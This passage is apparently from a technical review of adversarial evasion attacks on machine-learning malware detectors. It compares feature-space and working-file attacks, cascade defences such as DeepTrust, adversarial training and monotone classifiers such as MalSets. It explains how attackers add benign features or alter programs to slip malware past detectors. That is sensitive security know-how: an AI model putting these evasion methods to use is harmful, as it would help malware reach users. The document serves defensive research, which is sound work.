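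Suppose a malicious app scores 1.4 and needs a score below 0 to evade detection. It lacks four features, with weights of −1.2, −0.5, −0.2 and −0.1. Adding the first two lowers its score to −0.3. If all four weights were −0.5, their total would be the same, but the attacker would need three additions. With this protection, SecSVM detected only about two percentage points less unmodified malware than DREBIN. But an attacker allowed 100 changes can still get nearly all of the malware past it.

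### "266% better" and four in five missed

Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues report that DeepTrust outperformed the next-best competitor, SecSVM, by 266% at 100 changes. DeepTrust detected 249 of the 1,250 malicious apps, and SecSVM detected 68. DeepTrust missed the other 1,001 apps, or four in five. It had missed 271 of these before the attack. The other 730 were among the 979 apps it had originally detected, which gives an ASR of about 75%.

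DeepTrust's relative lead looks large because SecSVM detected so few of the altered apps. As the budget rose from 25 to 100 changes, that lead grew from 189% to 266%, even though the absolute gap fell from 28.3 to 14.5 percentage points. At 100 changes, DeepTrust missed 15% fewer apps than SecSVM. The difference is far too large to be due to chance in which apps were chosen, but DeepTrust would still leave a user exposed to most of the altered malware.

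The size of the lead also depends on the methods it was measured against. SecSVM was one of the organisers' baselines. SVM-CB limits the weights of features whose usefulness changes over time, and C-PCT helps a network learn from new apps without forgetting what it got right before. Neither was built mainly to resist evasion. At least one organiser had co-written the paper behind each of these three methods, so the field was narrow as well as small. No entry resembled the adversarially trained networks that Jafari and Shameli-Sendi tested, so the 266% can't be read as a lead over the best published defences.

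### Tree ensembles under a count budget

XGBoost had the fewest false positives in the table but almost no robustness to evasion. It detected 917 malicious apps before the attack, 2 after 25 changes and none after 50. The random forest still detected 31 malicious apps after 100 changes, slightly more than SVM-CB, but it had detected little more than half of the malware before the attack.

When features are binary, changing one always moves it across any threshold a tree applies to it. Random forests had seemed robust on DREBIN features in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, but that paper used attacks built on other models, whereas the competition's search used the forest's own scores.

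Tree ensembles had already looked fragile outside malware detection when attackers could change only a few features. *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios* (2020) reports that changing a single feature lowered a random forest's accuracy by about 40 percentage points on a spam dataset. Changing two features lowered accuracy to below 20% on that dataset and on a wine dataset.

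Tree ensembles can do very well when the budget instead limits the size of each change. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested network intrusion detectors and let the attacker change only features that a real attacker controls. At the largest budget, a random forest still detected 99.8% of the attack traffic and XGBoost 99.3% under an attack that queried them directly. The trees also remained robust when the study solved the evasion problem exactly, using the method of Kantchelian and colleagues, so a weak search can't explain the result. Limiting the size of each change prevents the attacker from moving feature values past many of the trees' cut-offs. Limiting only the number of changes to yes/no features doesn't prevent this, which is probably the main reason the same type of model can look nearly perfect in one study and useless in the other.

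### How DeepTrust's cascade works

DeepTrust contains two neural networks of identical shape that Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues trained differently. SAdvNet, the more robust one, received strong adversarial training, with ten passes per batch of apps and perturbations of up to 100 features. wAdvNet received a weaker version, with two passes per batch and perturbations of up to 75 features.

SAdvNet was also trained on softened labels, each the average of the app's true label (1 for malware, 0 for benign) and a random forest's score. For example, a malicious app that the forest scored at 0.6 had a label of 0.8. The softening is meant to prevent the overconfident, brittle boundaries that hard labels can produce.

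An averaging ensemble would combine the two networks' scores. DeepTrust instead consults them in order and outputs the score of only one:

1. If SAdvNet's score is at least 0.78, DeepTrust outputs that score and labels the app malware.
2. Otherwise, if wAdvNet's score is at least 0.5, DeepTrust outputs wAdvNet's score and again labels the app malware.
3. If wAdvNet's score is lower, an anomaly detector trained on benign apps decides whether to stop there and label the app benign.
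4. If it doesn't stop, DeepTrust returns to SAdvNet's score, now with a threshold of 0.5.

The published formula lets an app through at the third step if the anomaly detector's value is *high*. This makes sense only if a high value means the app resembles ordinary benign apps, which the paper doesn't state.

Unlike SAdvNet alone, the combination met the false-positive limit. It detected more malware than SAdvNet at 50 and 100 changes, but less at 25. This is fairly good evidence that the cascade helped against this attack. Which part of it helped is unclear, because no published test removes the anomaly detector from the winning system.

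### Testing the parts separately

Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues also ran an ablation, which tests a system's parts separately. For this experiment, they relaxed the 1% limit, used smaller networks and left out the anomaly detector. Each cascade paired a specially trained network with an ordinary one. On its own, the ordinary network flagged 19 benign apps and detected 15.3% of the malware at 25 changes and 5.2% at 100.

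The table compares each trained network alone, in a cascade, and in an ensemble that averages the two scores. The correlation is between the raw scores of the trained network and the ordinary network.

| Trained network | Correlation | Benign apps flagged: alone / cascade / average | Detection at 25 changes (%): alone / cascade / average | Detection at 100 changes (%): alone / cascade / average |
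|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softened labels, weight 0.2 | 0.97 | 23 / 28 / 19 | 20.6 / 23.4 / 15.8 | 5.8 / 6.6 / 4.4 |
| Softened labels, weight 0.4 | 0.93 | 39 / 44 / 19 | 16.4 / 22.2 / 14.7 | 6.6 / 7.2 / 5.0 |
| Adversarial training, 75 features | 0.82 | 53 / 83 / 26 | 31.4 / 40.1 / 21.3 | 10.0 / 10.6 / 5.8 |
| Adversarial training, 100 features | 0.87 | 78 / 60 / 21 | 37.7 / 37.1 / 21.7 | 9.6 / 10.4 / 6.7 |

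Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues conclude that cascades work best when their networks have learned the most dissimilar representations of the data. Their best example is the cascade with a correlation of 0.82, but its row appears to contain an error. By the published rule, these simpler cascades label an app malware if either network gives it a score of at least 0.5. A cascade must therefore flag at least as many benign apps as either network alone, and at most the sum of the two. The network trained with 100 features flagged 78 benign apps alone, so its cascade can't have flagged only 60. The cascade that uses the network trained with 75 features can't have flagged 83, because its two networks flagged 53 and 19, which add up to 72.

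Swapping the two cascades' results removes both contradictions. Every cascade then outperforms its trained network at every budget, which matches the paper's description. But the best cascade at 25 changes no longer contains the most dissimilar network. The gains at that budget are 2.9, 5.8, 2.4 and 5.8 points, from the highest correlation to the lowest, so they don't rise steadily with dissimilarity. At 100 changes, no cascade adds more than a point.

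Adversarial training improved detection far more than the cascade did in this experiment, roughly doubling the ordinary network's detection rate at 25 changes. The comparison with averaging also favours cascades less than it appears to, because the averaging ensembles flagged far fewer benign apps and would have caught more of the altered malware with a lower threshold.

### Resisting evasion or misleading the search

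A cascade can make an attack less successful in two ways. The altered vector may have to fool more than one network, and the scores used to guide the attacker's search may be misleading. Misleading scores protect the detector only against attackers who rely on them.

DeepTrust does both. In the following invented example, the anomaly detector never stops the process early, so an app evades detection only if both networks score it below 0.5.

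| Vector | SAdvNet | wAdvNet | Score the attacker sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| A | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Vector B is closer to evasion than A, because both networks give it a lower score. But the visible score rises from 0.55 for A to 0.60 for B, because DeepTrust switches from wAdvNet back to SAdvNet. A search that prefers low scores will keep A and may never reach C, which evades detection. As long as SAdvNet's score is at least 0.78, the attacker learns nothing about wAdvNet.

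Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues regard this unpredictability as a strength. They argue that returning to SAdvNet forces the attacker to adapt a third time, but the third stage contains no new network. An attacker with full knowledge could check both networks at once and would not be misled by the switching. PAD-SMA lost most of its apparent protection once an attack accounted for its second model. DeepTrust would probably keep some of its protection, because its networks are adversarially trained and SAdvNet resisted the same search fairly well on its own, but how much is unknown.

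Every vector that evades DeepTrust must also evade wAdvNet, so the cascade guarantees that DeepTrust's detection rate under the best possible attack is at least as high as wAdvNet's. This guarantee is weak because wAdvNet detected only 4.3% at 100 changes against the shared search, and a better attack could reduce that further.

The tuning is another reason for caution, because Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues chose training settings by rewarding networks for detecting validation malware altered within the competition's budgets of 25, 50 and 100 features. The rules allowed this, but it favours defences that suit the competition's attack. A test designed for DeepTrust would show whether its protection extends beyond that attack, but nobody appears to have published one by December 2026.

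### Altered apps, newer apps and later editions

DeepTrust did even better on real altered apps, although it was not an official entrant in that track. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues report that its detection rate fell only from 78.3% to 77.7%, an attack success rate of about 1%. C-PCT, the best official entry, fell from 59.2% to 35.8%, SecSVM from 75.4% to 11.7%, and DREBIN from 77.3% to 3.8%. The paper's results section correctly gives DeepTrust's lead over C-PCT as 117%. The 217% lead given in its introduction is actually DeepTrust's detection rate as a percentage of C-PCT's.

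The attack on real apps was also a search guided by the score, so the near-perfect result may owe as much to misdirection as the feature-space result does. The attack may also have been too limited. Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) argue in *DroidBreaker* that existing attacks on real Android apps are largely impractical, and that those that inject only a narrow range of components have limited effect. Two of the competition's organisers, Sotgiu and Biggio, co-wrote the paper.

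The order at the top was different in the track on newer apps, which involved no attack. DREBIN, which had missed every malicious app when attackers could make 100 changes, came first with 0.793 on a measure that summarises F1 scores over four test periods. DeepTrust came second with 0.782.

The Android competition doesn't seem to have returned to SaTML in 2026. The four contests in SaTML's *Competitions* for that year concern AI in space operations, hidden backdoors in language models, AI agents and private databases. ELSA had planned periodic evaluation rounds, however, and the European Commission extended the network's funding to the end of August 2026, according to CVC's *European Research Network of Excellence “ELSA” Extended until August 2026* (2025).

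## Do feature-space results hold for working files?

A feature-space attack ends with a row of numbers, and only a file can do harm. The step from "this vector evades the detector" to "malware evades the detector" rests on three premises:

1. Some file has that feature vector.
2. The file still works as malware.
3. The attacker can find the file.

Most of the attacks described so far were not tested on working files. Park (2020) pointed out in *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers* that many proposed attacks produce a feature vector but no executable.

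### From the vector to the file

Feature extraction can give many files the same vector, and many possible vectors do not correspond to any file. *REPLICANT* (2026) describes the extraction as often lossy, so no formula can convert a vector back into a program. Researchers call this the inverse feature-mapping problem.

A file that does have the right vector may be useless to the attacker. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, list four kinds of constraint on a real attack:

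- **Available transformations:** the attacker can make only certain changes, for instance additions.
- **Preserved semantics:** the program must still do what it did before.
- **Plausibility:** the file must look genuine to a person who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing:** the changes must survive any clean-up before classification, such as the removal of unused code.

No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave identically, so researchers rely on tests. An attack can also satisfy some of the constraints on working files and break others. Grosse and colleagues added entries only to an app's manifest, which doesn't change its behaviour, but Pierazzi and colleagues note that a defender could detect and remove permissions the app never uses.

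Finding the file is hard because the gradient stops at the feature vector. It shows which numbers to change, while the attacker has to choose edits to a program, and an edit rarely changes one number at a time. A piece of code that contains a wanted feature usually needs other code to be valid, and that code has features of its own. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. If *δ* is the perturbation the attacker wanted and *η* the side effects, the new file *z*′ has the vector

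Φ(*z*′) = *x* + *δ* + *η*

Suppose an app has a malware score of 0.8 and evades detection below 0. Adding a feature with a weight of −1.0 would lower the score to −0.2. If the code that carries this feature also adds two others, with weights of 0.3 and 0.1, the score is 0.2 and the detector still catches the app. If those weights were −0.3 and 0.1 instead, the score would be −0.4, and the side effects would help the attacker. Nobody can compute the side effects, *η*, exactly in advance for every program, and the same addition can have different side effects in different apps.

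Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an evading file can exist only if an evading vector exists within the feature-space limits. They also prove that such a vector guarantees an evading file if the attacker knows file changes that can produce every permitted vector. This condition is realistic for photographs, where an attacker can set each pixel separately, but seldom for software.

The first result formally justifies treating feature-space attacks as a worst case, but it holds only if the feature-space limits follow from the constraints on files. A budget of 0.1 per feature, chosen because other papers use it, is not guaranteed to meet this condition.

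### More changes needed, same outcome

Pierazzi and colleagues tested how much one can learn about real apps from a count of changed features. They trained DREBIN's linear classifier and SecSVM on two thirds of a collection of about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018. They then added material from benign apps to malicious ones. The attacker had full knowledge of the model.

Every app that Pierazzi and colleagues managed to alter evaded its classifier. SecSVM forced the attacker to add more features, as its designers intended, but this hardly affected the finished apps. Their size and other general statistics were similar for both classifiers and mostly stayed within the normal range for benign apps. Altering an app usually took under 100 seconds. The researchers conclude that measuring the attacker's effort by the size of the perturbation overestimates the robustness of SecSVM.

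The 100% figure leaves out apps on which the editing software crashed, and the only check that the others still worked was installing and running them on an emulator. Even before the attack, SecSVM caught only 4,108 of the 5,952 malicious test apps (69%), while the ordinary classifier caught 5,330 (90%). Even with these qualifications, the perturbation count remains a poor measure of effort.

### Training on vectors and testing on PDFs

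Feature-space attacks may still be useful for training detectors, even if their success rates are unrealistic. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2019) tested this on four PDF malware detectors. Two, SL2013 and Hidost, use yes/no features that record which paths occur in a file's internal structure. The other two are versions of PDFRate, which uses a file's metadata and content. PDFRate-R has numerical features, and PDFRate-B records only whether each one is zero.

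The test attack, EvadeML, is an evolutionary search that adds, removes and swaps objects in a PDF and checks in an isolated environment that the file still behaves maliciously. Tong and colleagues compared two ways of preparing for it. One repeatedly retrained the detector on files that EvadeML had altered. The other repeatedly retrained it on feature vectors that minimised

*f*(*x*′) + *λ*‖*x*′ − *x*‖²

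where *f* is the malware score and *λ* sets how heavily the attack penalises distance from the original vector *x*. There is no fixed budget here, so a smaller *λ* means a stronger attack.

The table shows the percentage of 100 malicious test PDFs for which EvadeML failed to find an evading version.

| Detector | No defence | Trained on vectors | Trained on vectors, conserved features locked | Trained on altered files |
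|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
| Hidost | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |
| PDFRate-R | 2 | 100 | not defined | 96 |
| PDFRate-B | 100 | 100 | 100 | not needed |

Feature-space training fully protected the content-based detector with numerical features. It also helped the structure-based detectors a lot, but they still did 28 to 34 points worse than with training on altered files, a gap far too large to be due to chance with 100 test files. PDFRate-B needed no defence, which surprised Tong and colleagues. EvadeML could apparently change the values of PDFRate's features much more easily than it could move them to or from zero.

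Tong and colleagues closed most of the gap by setting the budget for conserved features to zero in the training attack and leaving the rest of the attack unchanged. They define conserved features as those an attacker cannot change in isolation without breaking the malicious function, such as the structural path that leads to the harmful script. They found eight among SL2013's 6,087 features, seven in Hidost and four in PDFRate-B.

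Locking eight of the 6,087 features can make such a difference because an unrestricted attack can delete what makes the file harmful. The resulting vector describes a broken PDF, and training the detector to call it malware doesn't help it detect real attacks. This is probably also why ordinary feature-space training noticeably reduced Hidost's detection rate when few false positives were allowed. With the conserved features locked, the structure-based detectors also did better on unmodified files.

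Ordinary statistics would not have found the conserved features. When Tong and colleagues forced a linear model to keep only eight of SL2013's features, just three of them were conserved. Many features that are good at separating malware from benign files reflect malware writers' habits, such as leaving out a document's author, and are easy to change. Expert judgement is not a reliable substitute either. Locking only the features that involve JavaScript raised SL2013's robustness to 100% but Hidost's to only 53%.

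Training on altered files also had a serious weakness, as it often failed to protect against other attacks. Most of the detectors hardened with EvadeML caught none of MalGAN's samples, while those trained on vectors with conserved features locked caught all of them. (MalGAN produced vectors here, not working files, but it only adds features, which an attacker could plausibly do in a PDF.) An attack that placed malicious content inside benign PDFs also defeated most of the EvadeML-hardened detectors. Bostani and colleagues found a similar problem on Android, where training on one realistic attack gave a network almost no protection against another.

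Another attack exploited a flaw in PDFRate's feature extractor to hide the conserved features from the detector. A classifier that used only those features then missed every file. But the version of PDFRate-B trained on vectors with those features locked still caught 98%, because it had also learned to use other features. Locking a feature during training is therefore less risky than relying on it for detection.

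### Why unrealistic examples help in some domains

The PDF results suggest that realism matters, but Dyrmishi and colleagues found a case in which it didn't. Their retraining on Windows malware, which barely helped, was one of three experiments. In another, they trained networks to recognise traffic from infected computers and tested them with an attack that respects the rules linking the features. On one dataset, training on PGD examples, which ignore those rules, raised the share of attacked traffic the network caught from 0% to 100%.

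No PGD example satisfied the known rules in either the traffic or the malware experiment, so validity can't explain why PGD training worked in one and failed in the other. Dyrmishi and colleagues looked instead at the direction and size of the perturbations. They compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two changes that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The similarity between PGD's changes and those of the realistic attack averaged 0.88 to 0.97 on the traffic datasets and 0.39 on malware. In the traffic data, both attacks also made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent through one port.

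On malware, PGD slightly changed nearly all of the 24,222 features, while the attack on real programs changed 266 features every time and left most others alone. Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the sizes of the changes by dividing the length of each one by the distance from the original file to the nearest benign one. The average was 0.02 for PGD and 42 for the attack on real programs, but the 42 is unreliable. Their table lists a standard deviation of 0 for that attack and 629 for a different attack with an average of 0.02, and the 629 is impossible for a quantity that can't be negative. The two standard deviations have probably been swapped, in which case a few extreme files account for most of the 42.

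Raising the number of unrealistic training examples from 1,500 to 6,000 did not change the detection rate for altered malware. In a third experiment, on text, unrealistic examples gave partial protection. Accuracy on film reviews under one word-replacement attack rose from 12% to 20%, compared with 28% after training on realistic examples.

The traffic result is encouraging for feature-space training, but the "realistic" attack in that experiment also edited feature vectors. Dyrmishi and colleagues claim, based on the attack's design, that those vectors could be turned back into traffic. Feature-space training failed in the malware experiment, the only one that tested it against actual files.

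### 100% against 13%

Li and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on the same Windows malware detector in April 2026. The detector adapts to new malware every month by training on older labelled files together with 500 recent ones. It converts each file into an image and classifies the image with a neural network first trained on photographs. Because its inputs are pixels rather than summary measurements like EMBER's, the results apply to tabular detectors only by analogy.

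The feature-space attack, PGD, could change each pixel by at most 2/255 or 8/255. The file attack, MalGuise, alters the structure of a program's code in ways meant to preserve its function. Li and colleagues counted successes on the malware that all versions of the detector caught, over five test months and three false-positive limits. Against the undefended detector, PGD succeeded 100% of the time at both pixel limits, and MalGuise succeeded 13% of the time.

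The attacks differed in what the attacker knew as well as in whether they had to produce a working file, so the 87-point gap can't be attributed to the file requirement alone. PGD used the model's gradients, while MalGuise had access only to the malware score, had a limited number of tries and could enlarge the file only slightly. The competition's altered-app track also combined these two factors, since Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues describe an attacker there who knows neither the model nor its features. A file attack guided by full knowledge of the detector might do much better than 13%.

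The type of detector also matters. On the same malware, Li and colleagues found that MalGuise succeeded more than 90% of the time against MalConv, which reads raw bytes. They suggest that the image-based detector resists the attack because its network learned to recognise large-scale patterns, so a few local changes barely affect it. That is plausible, but they did not test it by swapping in a different network. A tabular detector might be easier to evade, since a local change can shift the file's totals, counts and proportions at once.

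Nobody tried to build programs from the PGD vectors. PGD changes pixels throughout the image. In such detectors pixels usually correspond to bytes, and if they do here, a matching file would have small changes throughout its code and would almost certainly not run. The 100% success rate shows that the network's decisions are fragile, but it doesn't test any of the three premises.

### Each defence stops its own attack

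Li and colleagues then trained several defended versions, and the table gives average percentages for the main ones. "New" means they altered only the recent training files, and "old and new" means they altered the older ones too.

| Training | PGD success at 8/255 | File-change success | Unmodified malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 12.9 | 70.3 |
| PGD at 2/255, new | 99.9 | 15.0 | 68.4 |
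| PGD at 2/255, old and new | 75.9 | 13.8 | 66.6 |
| PGD at 8/255, new | 79.5 | 14.1 | 58.8 |
| PGD at 8/255, old and new | 12.1 | 10.2 | 57.5 |
| File changes, new | 100 | 5.1 | 70.0 |
| File changes, old and new | 100 | 3.2 | 31.3 |

PGD training worked well when the training and attack budgets matched. Training at 2/255 on old and new files cut the success rate of a 2/255 attack from 100% to 3.2%, but an attack at 8/255 still succeeded 75.9% of the time. Training at 8/255 reduced that to 12.1%. Li and colleagues describe this as overfitting to one perturbation size. That description may be too strong, since any defence should do worse against a budget four times as large, but a defender who underestimates the attack budget by that much has little protection.

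The larger training budget also lowered detection of unmodified malware to 57.5%, 12.8 percentage points less than without a defence. With a budget of 2/255, the drop was 3.7 points.

None of the PGD training reliably protected against altered files. Success rates ranged from 10.2% to 15.0%, compared with 12.9% for the undefended detector, and they varied from month to month by more than these differences. Training on altered files did not protect against PGD, which still succeeded every time at both budgets. It did protect against MalGuise, the attack it was meant for. When only the recent files were altered, MalGuise's success rate fell to 5.1%, and the detector caught almost as much unmodified malware as before. Altering the older files as well lowered the success rate by another two points, but detection of unmodified malware fell to 31.3%.

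### The case for a cheap worst case

Speed is the usual argument for working in feature space. Dyrmishi and colleagues needed about 0.002 seconds to compute a PGD example in feature space and 45 seconds to produce an altered Windows program that still ran. At those speeds, 1,500 PGD examples take three seconds, and 1,500 working programs take almost 19 hours.

The difference in time shrinks when a defender needs few altered files. In Li and colleagues' experiment, training on altered versions of the recent malware took 0.76 hours a month in total, slightly less than PGD training on old and new files (0.90 hours). Altering the older malware too raised the total to 18.4 hours and ruined ordinary detection.

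A feature-space test can also rule out file attacks that nobody has invented yet. If no permitted vector evades the detector, and the permitted set includes the vector of every file an attacker could make, then no file attack will succeed. A failed file attack shows only that one particular set of changes did not work. Tong and colleagues obtained a practical version of this advantage when feature-space training gave them broader protection.

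### When the worst case isn't the worst

That assurance no longer holds if the budget excludes changes that real files allow. The earlier example classifier scores files as 2*a* − *b* + 0.5*c* − 1, and the malware is at (1, 0, 1). With a budget of 0.3 per feature, the lowest score any attack can reach is 0.45, so the measured success rate is 0%. But if *b* were a rescaled file size, an attacker could be free to enlarge the file beyond any size in the training data. Raising *b* to 2 would give a score of −0.5, and the working file would evade detection without any change to *a* or *c*.

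Gimenez and colleagues note that attackers can make such changes by padding a program with useless content, but Tong and colleagues point out that a tiny change can destroy a file's malicious function. Distance in feature space is therefore a poor guide to how much effort an attack takes and how much of the file's malicious function remains.

Locked features can fail in the same way. Allowing no change to a conserved feature assumes that the attacker can't hide it from the extractor, and the flaw in PDFRate's extractor made that assumption false.

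Critics also doubt the value of feature-space testing when the attack budget is large. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) argues that the need to map a perturbation back to a working program always confounds feature-space attacks, and it argues for generating attacks on the programs themselves instead. Bostani and colleagues complain that studies of adversarial training vary the realism of examples in isolation or rely on weak attacks, leaving the practical value of such training poorly understood. Published feature-space results have both overstated and understated the threat. PGD's 100% success rate greatly overstated what one file attack could do to the image-based detector, while counting changed features made SecSVM look safer than it was.

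Feature-space testing is thus justified for fewer purposes than the literature uses it for. It can rule out attacks if the search is thorough and its limits come from what files allow, and it can expose a fragile model with little effort. Its success rate does not estimate how much working malware would get through, which also depends on the rest of the system. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports that the security of a malware classifier in a widely used service depended partly on a single neural network, which an attacker could fool by changing a few bytes of a file. It recommends studying attacks within whole deployed systems, because testing one model in isolation can miss both the weaknesses and the safeguards around it.

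## Classifiers that additions cannot fool

Attackers usually add material to malware instead of removing it. A defender can exploit this with a monotone classifier, whose malware score never falls when an attacker adds features, so additions alone cannot get detected malware past it. However, a monotone classifier usually misses more unmodified malware than an ordinary one.

### How benign features outweigh malicious ones

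A linear model adds up the evidence for and against malware, so an attacker can outweigh a file's malicious features by adding enough features with negative weights. In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) tested this on a model that looks for short byte sequences in Windows programs. Adding the 41 sequences with the most negative weights got every malicious file past the model.

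Neural networks that sum their inputs have the same weakness, and Herzog and colleagues distinguish two forms of it. In cancellation, added benign features cancel out malicious evidence inside the network. If a malicious string contributes 2 to a unit in the first layer and three added strings contribute −0.7 each, the total is −0.1 and the unit switches off. In accumulation, the malicious evidence remains, but the added features activate enough benign-leaning units to outweigh it. A white-box attack on DeepDrebin did both, reducing how often malware-leaning units were active from 28% to 13% of the time and increasing it for benign-leaning units from 18% to 29%.

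### Why a monotone classifier withstands any number of additions

A classifier *f* is monotone if *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*x*′) whenever *x*ᵢ ≤ *x*′ᵢ for every feature *i*. Suppose it detects a malicious file with the vector *x*, so that *f*(*x*) ≥ *t*, where *t* is the decision threshold. Under the addition-only rule, the attacker can change entries from 0 to 1 but cannot lower any, so every entry of the new vector *x*′ is at least as large as before. Therefore

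*f*(*x*′) ≥ *f*(*x*) ≥ *t*

and the classifier still detects the file. The proof doesn't mention the number of additions or the attacker's knowledge, so it holds without a budget and against a white-box attack.

A linear model is monotone if none of its weights are negative. Under this constraint, the weights of benign features tend towards zero during training, and the model flags only files that contain enough evidence of malice.

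For real files, the feature extractor must be monotone too. Gimenez and colleagues prove that no sequence of file changes can evade a monotone classifier if none of the changes lowers a feature. They also prove a converse, that any detector that withstands a given set of file changes is equivalent to some processing of the features followed by a monotone classifier. The proof of the converse orders the feature vectors by the robust detector's score, so it doesn't show how to find such a detector.

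### The first estimates of the cost

In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) built a monotone tree ensemble using data on 1.1 million Windows programs. They looked for features that an attacker can easily change in only one direction. They dropped some kinds of features, such as network addresses, and recoded others. A trusted company's digital signature is easy to remove but hard to obtain, so they used a feature that equals 1 when the signature is missing. They also replaced counts with yes/no features, such as whether a program opened at least 32 files.

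On programs scanned after the training period, an ordinary ensemble with all the features detected 74.6% of the malware, and the monotone one detected 61.9%. Both had false-positive rates of about 1%. Incer and colleagues present this loss of about 13 percentage points as the trade-off for security. The monotone ensemble also had fewer features, so the monotonicity constraint may account for only part of the loss. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) cites the loss as evidence that full monotonicity is a strong requirement. It describes narrower guarantees, such as one against insertions in all but one of the main branches of a PDF's structure.

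Fleshman and colleagues similarly found that forbidding negative weights lowered the byte-sequence model's accuracy from 95.5% to 91.1%, mostly because the model missed more malware.

A defender can avoid much of this loss by running both kinds of classifier and flagging a file if either one does. One combination that Incer and colleagues tried detected 73% of unmodified malware with a false-positive rate of 1.1%, almost matching the ordinary classifier. Additions cannot hide the 56% of malware that the monotone classifier detected, but they can still hide the 17% that only the ordinary classifier detected.

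Microsoft says it has used monotone models alongside its ordinary classifiers since late 2018. It acknowledges that the monotone models detect less malware overall, but reports that each month, on an average of 200,000 devices, one of them blocks malware that its other models miss.

### How MalSets keeps the strongest evidence

Herzog and colleagues tried to lower the cost with a different architecture, MalSets, which scores an Android app in four steps:

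1. A general-purpose text encoder turns each of the app's DREBIN strings into a list of 3,072 numbers.
2. A small neural network converts each list separately into 200 values, none of them negative.
3. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets keeps the largest value that any string produced.
4. It adds up these 200 maxima using weights that cannot be negative.

MalSets is monotone because adding strings can raise a maximum but never lower it, and the last step turns higher maxima into an equal or higher score. For example, if a malicious string has a value of 0.9 in one position, adding a thousand harmless strings with values of 0.2 leaves the maximum at 0.9, whereas in a sum their contributions would accumulate.

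The network in the second step can have negative weights because it handles each string separately, so an added string cannot change the values of the others. This gives MalSets much more freedom than a standard network, which normally needs non-negative weights in every layer. When Herzog and colleagues constrained only DeepDrebin's last layer, the white-box attack still succeeded every time.

Keeping the maximum does not by itself protect the classifier. If the weights in the fourth step are unrestricted, an attacker can raise the values in positions that count as benign. The white-box attack succeeded 96.5% of the time against this version.

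The text encoder also lets MalSets process strings that first appeared after training and so have no column in a fixed table. These strings made up 85% of the distinct strings in the test period.

### Five attackers and 30 months of apps

The experiment used 224,965 apps from Google Play, dated 2021 to 2024, about a tenth of them malicious. Herzog and colleagues trained each detector on the apps from 2021. From January 2022, they updated it every month with the correct labels of 400 new apps, usually those with the least certain predictions. The results cover the 30 months from July 2022.

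Herzog and colleagues compared their models with twelve baselines, eleven of them non-monotone. All five attackers add material from benign apps, up to 100 pieces per malicious app, and differ mainly in what they know. They calculated the effects of these attacks from recorded feature changes and did not build each altered app. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, with averages over the eleven non-monotone baselines and two unconstrained versions of the new model.

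| Attacker | What the attacker knows about the detector | Average, non-monotone | RAMDA | Monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind random | Nothing | 62.3 | 12.2 | 0 |
| Informed random | The features | 82.8 | 15.3 | 0 |
| AdvDroidZero | The features and the answers to queries | 61.3 | 15.3 | 0 |
| EvadeDroid | The features and the answers to queries | 89.5 | 36.5 | 0 |
| White-box | Everything | 96.4 | 64.4 | 0 |

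The white-box attacker succeeded at least 95.7% of the time against every non-monotone baseline except RAMDA, which combines two neural networks and, in its original design, uses features chosen for robustness. Even the blind attacker, who knows nothing about the detector, succeeded more than half the time on average. AdvDroidZero queries the detector but did no better than blind chance on average, which suggests that its search was poor.

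The zero success rates follow from the proof. Testing the monotone models with more addition-only attacks could reveal a programming error but could not strengthen the guarantee.

### What the guarantee costs

Without an attack, MalSets has an F1 score of 38.4, compared with 48.1 for its unconstrained version. Both scores are low. A detector would also score 38.4 if it caught 38.4% of the malware and was right about 38.4% of the apps it flagged. The table compares the drop in F1 caused by the constraint across model types.

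| Model | Unconstrained F1 | Monotone F1 | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (DREBIN) | 30.5 | 23.6 | 23% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37% |
| DeepDrebin | 37.5 | 13.1 | 65% |
| New architecture, 10,000 strings | 42.9 | 35.0 | 18% |
| New architecture, all strings (MalSets) | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20% |

The monotone trees are adapted from the model by Incer and colleagues, and MalSets scores 14.5 points higher than these trees. It also scores slightly higher than most of the ordinary baselines, though two of them do better without an attack.

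Keeping the maximum explains little of this improvement. When Herzog and colleagues summed the non-negative values instead, the model remained monotone and scored 36.3, only 2.1 points less. The ability to handle unseen strings isn't essential either, since a version with a fixed list of 100,000 strings and no text encoder scored 40.5, higher than MalSets, although its confidence scores were less reliable. Most of the gain over a fully non-negative DeepDrebin therefore seems to come from processing each string with an unrestricted network before combining the evidence.

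Using more strings helps a monotone detector separate malware from similar benign apps. If a benign app contains all of a malicious app's strings that the detector uses, the detector must score the benign app at least as high, so it can't catch the malware without also raising a false alarm. Herzog and colleagues appear to find such an overlap for 32% of the malware when the detector uses 10,000 strings, 14% with 100,000 and 3% with all of them.

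Whether the guarantee justifies losing 9.7 points of F1 depends on how many attackers adapt and how quickly the defender learns about them. If the white-box attacker alters all the malware and none of the altered apps enter the training data, the unconstrained version's F1 falls to 2.3. If the altered apps enter the pool for labelling, its F1 recovers to 36.7, almost as high as that of MalSets. An attacker can limit this recovery by adding enough material to make the detector confident that the app is benign, so that nobody selects it for labelling. The unconstrained version's F1 then reaches only 30.3.

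### Changes that the proof does not cover

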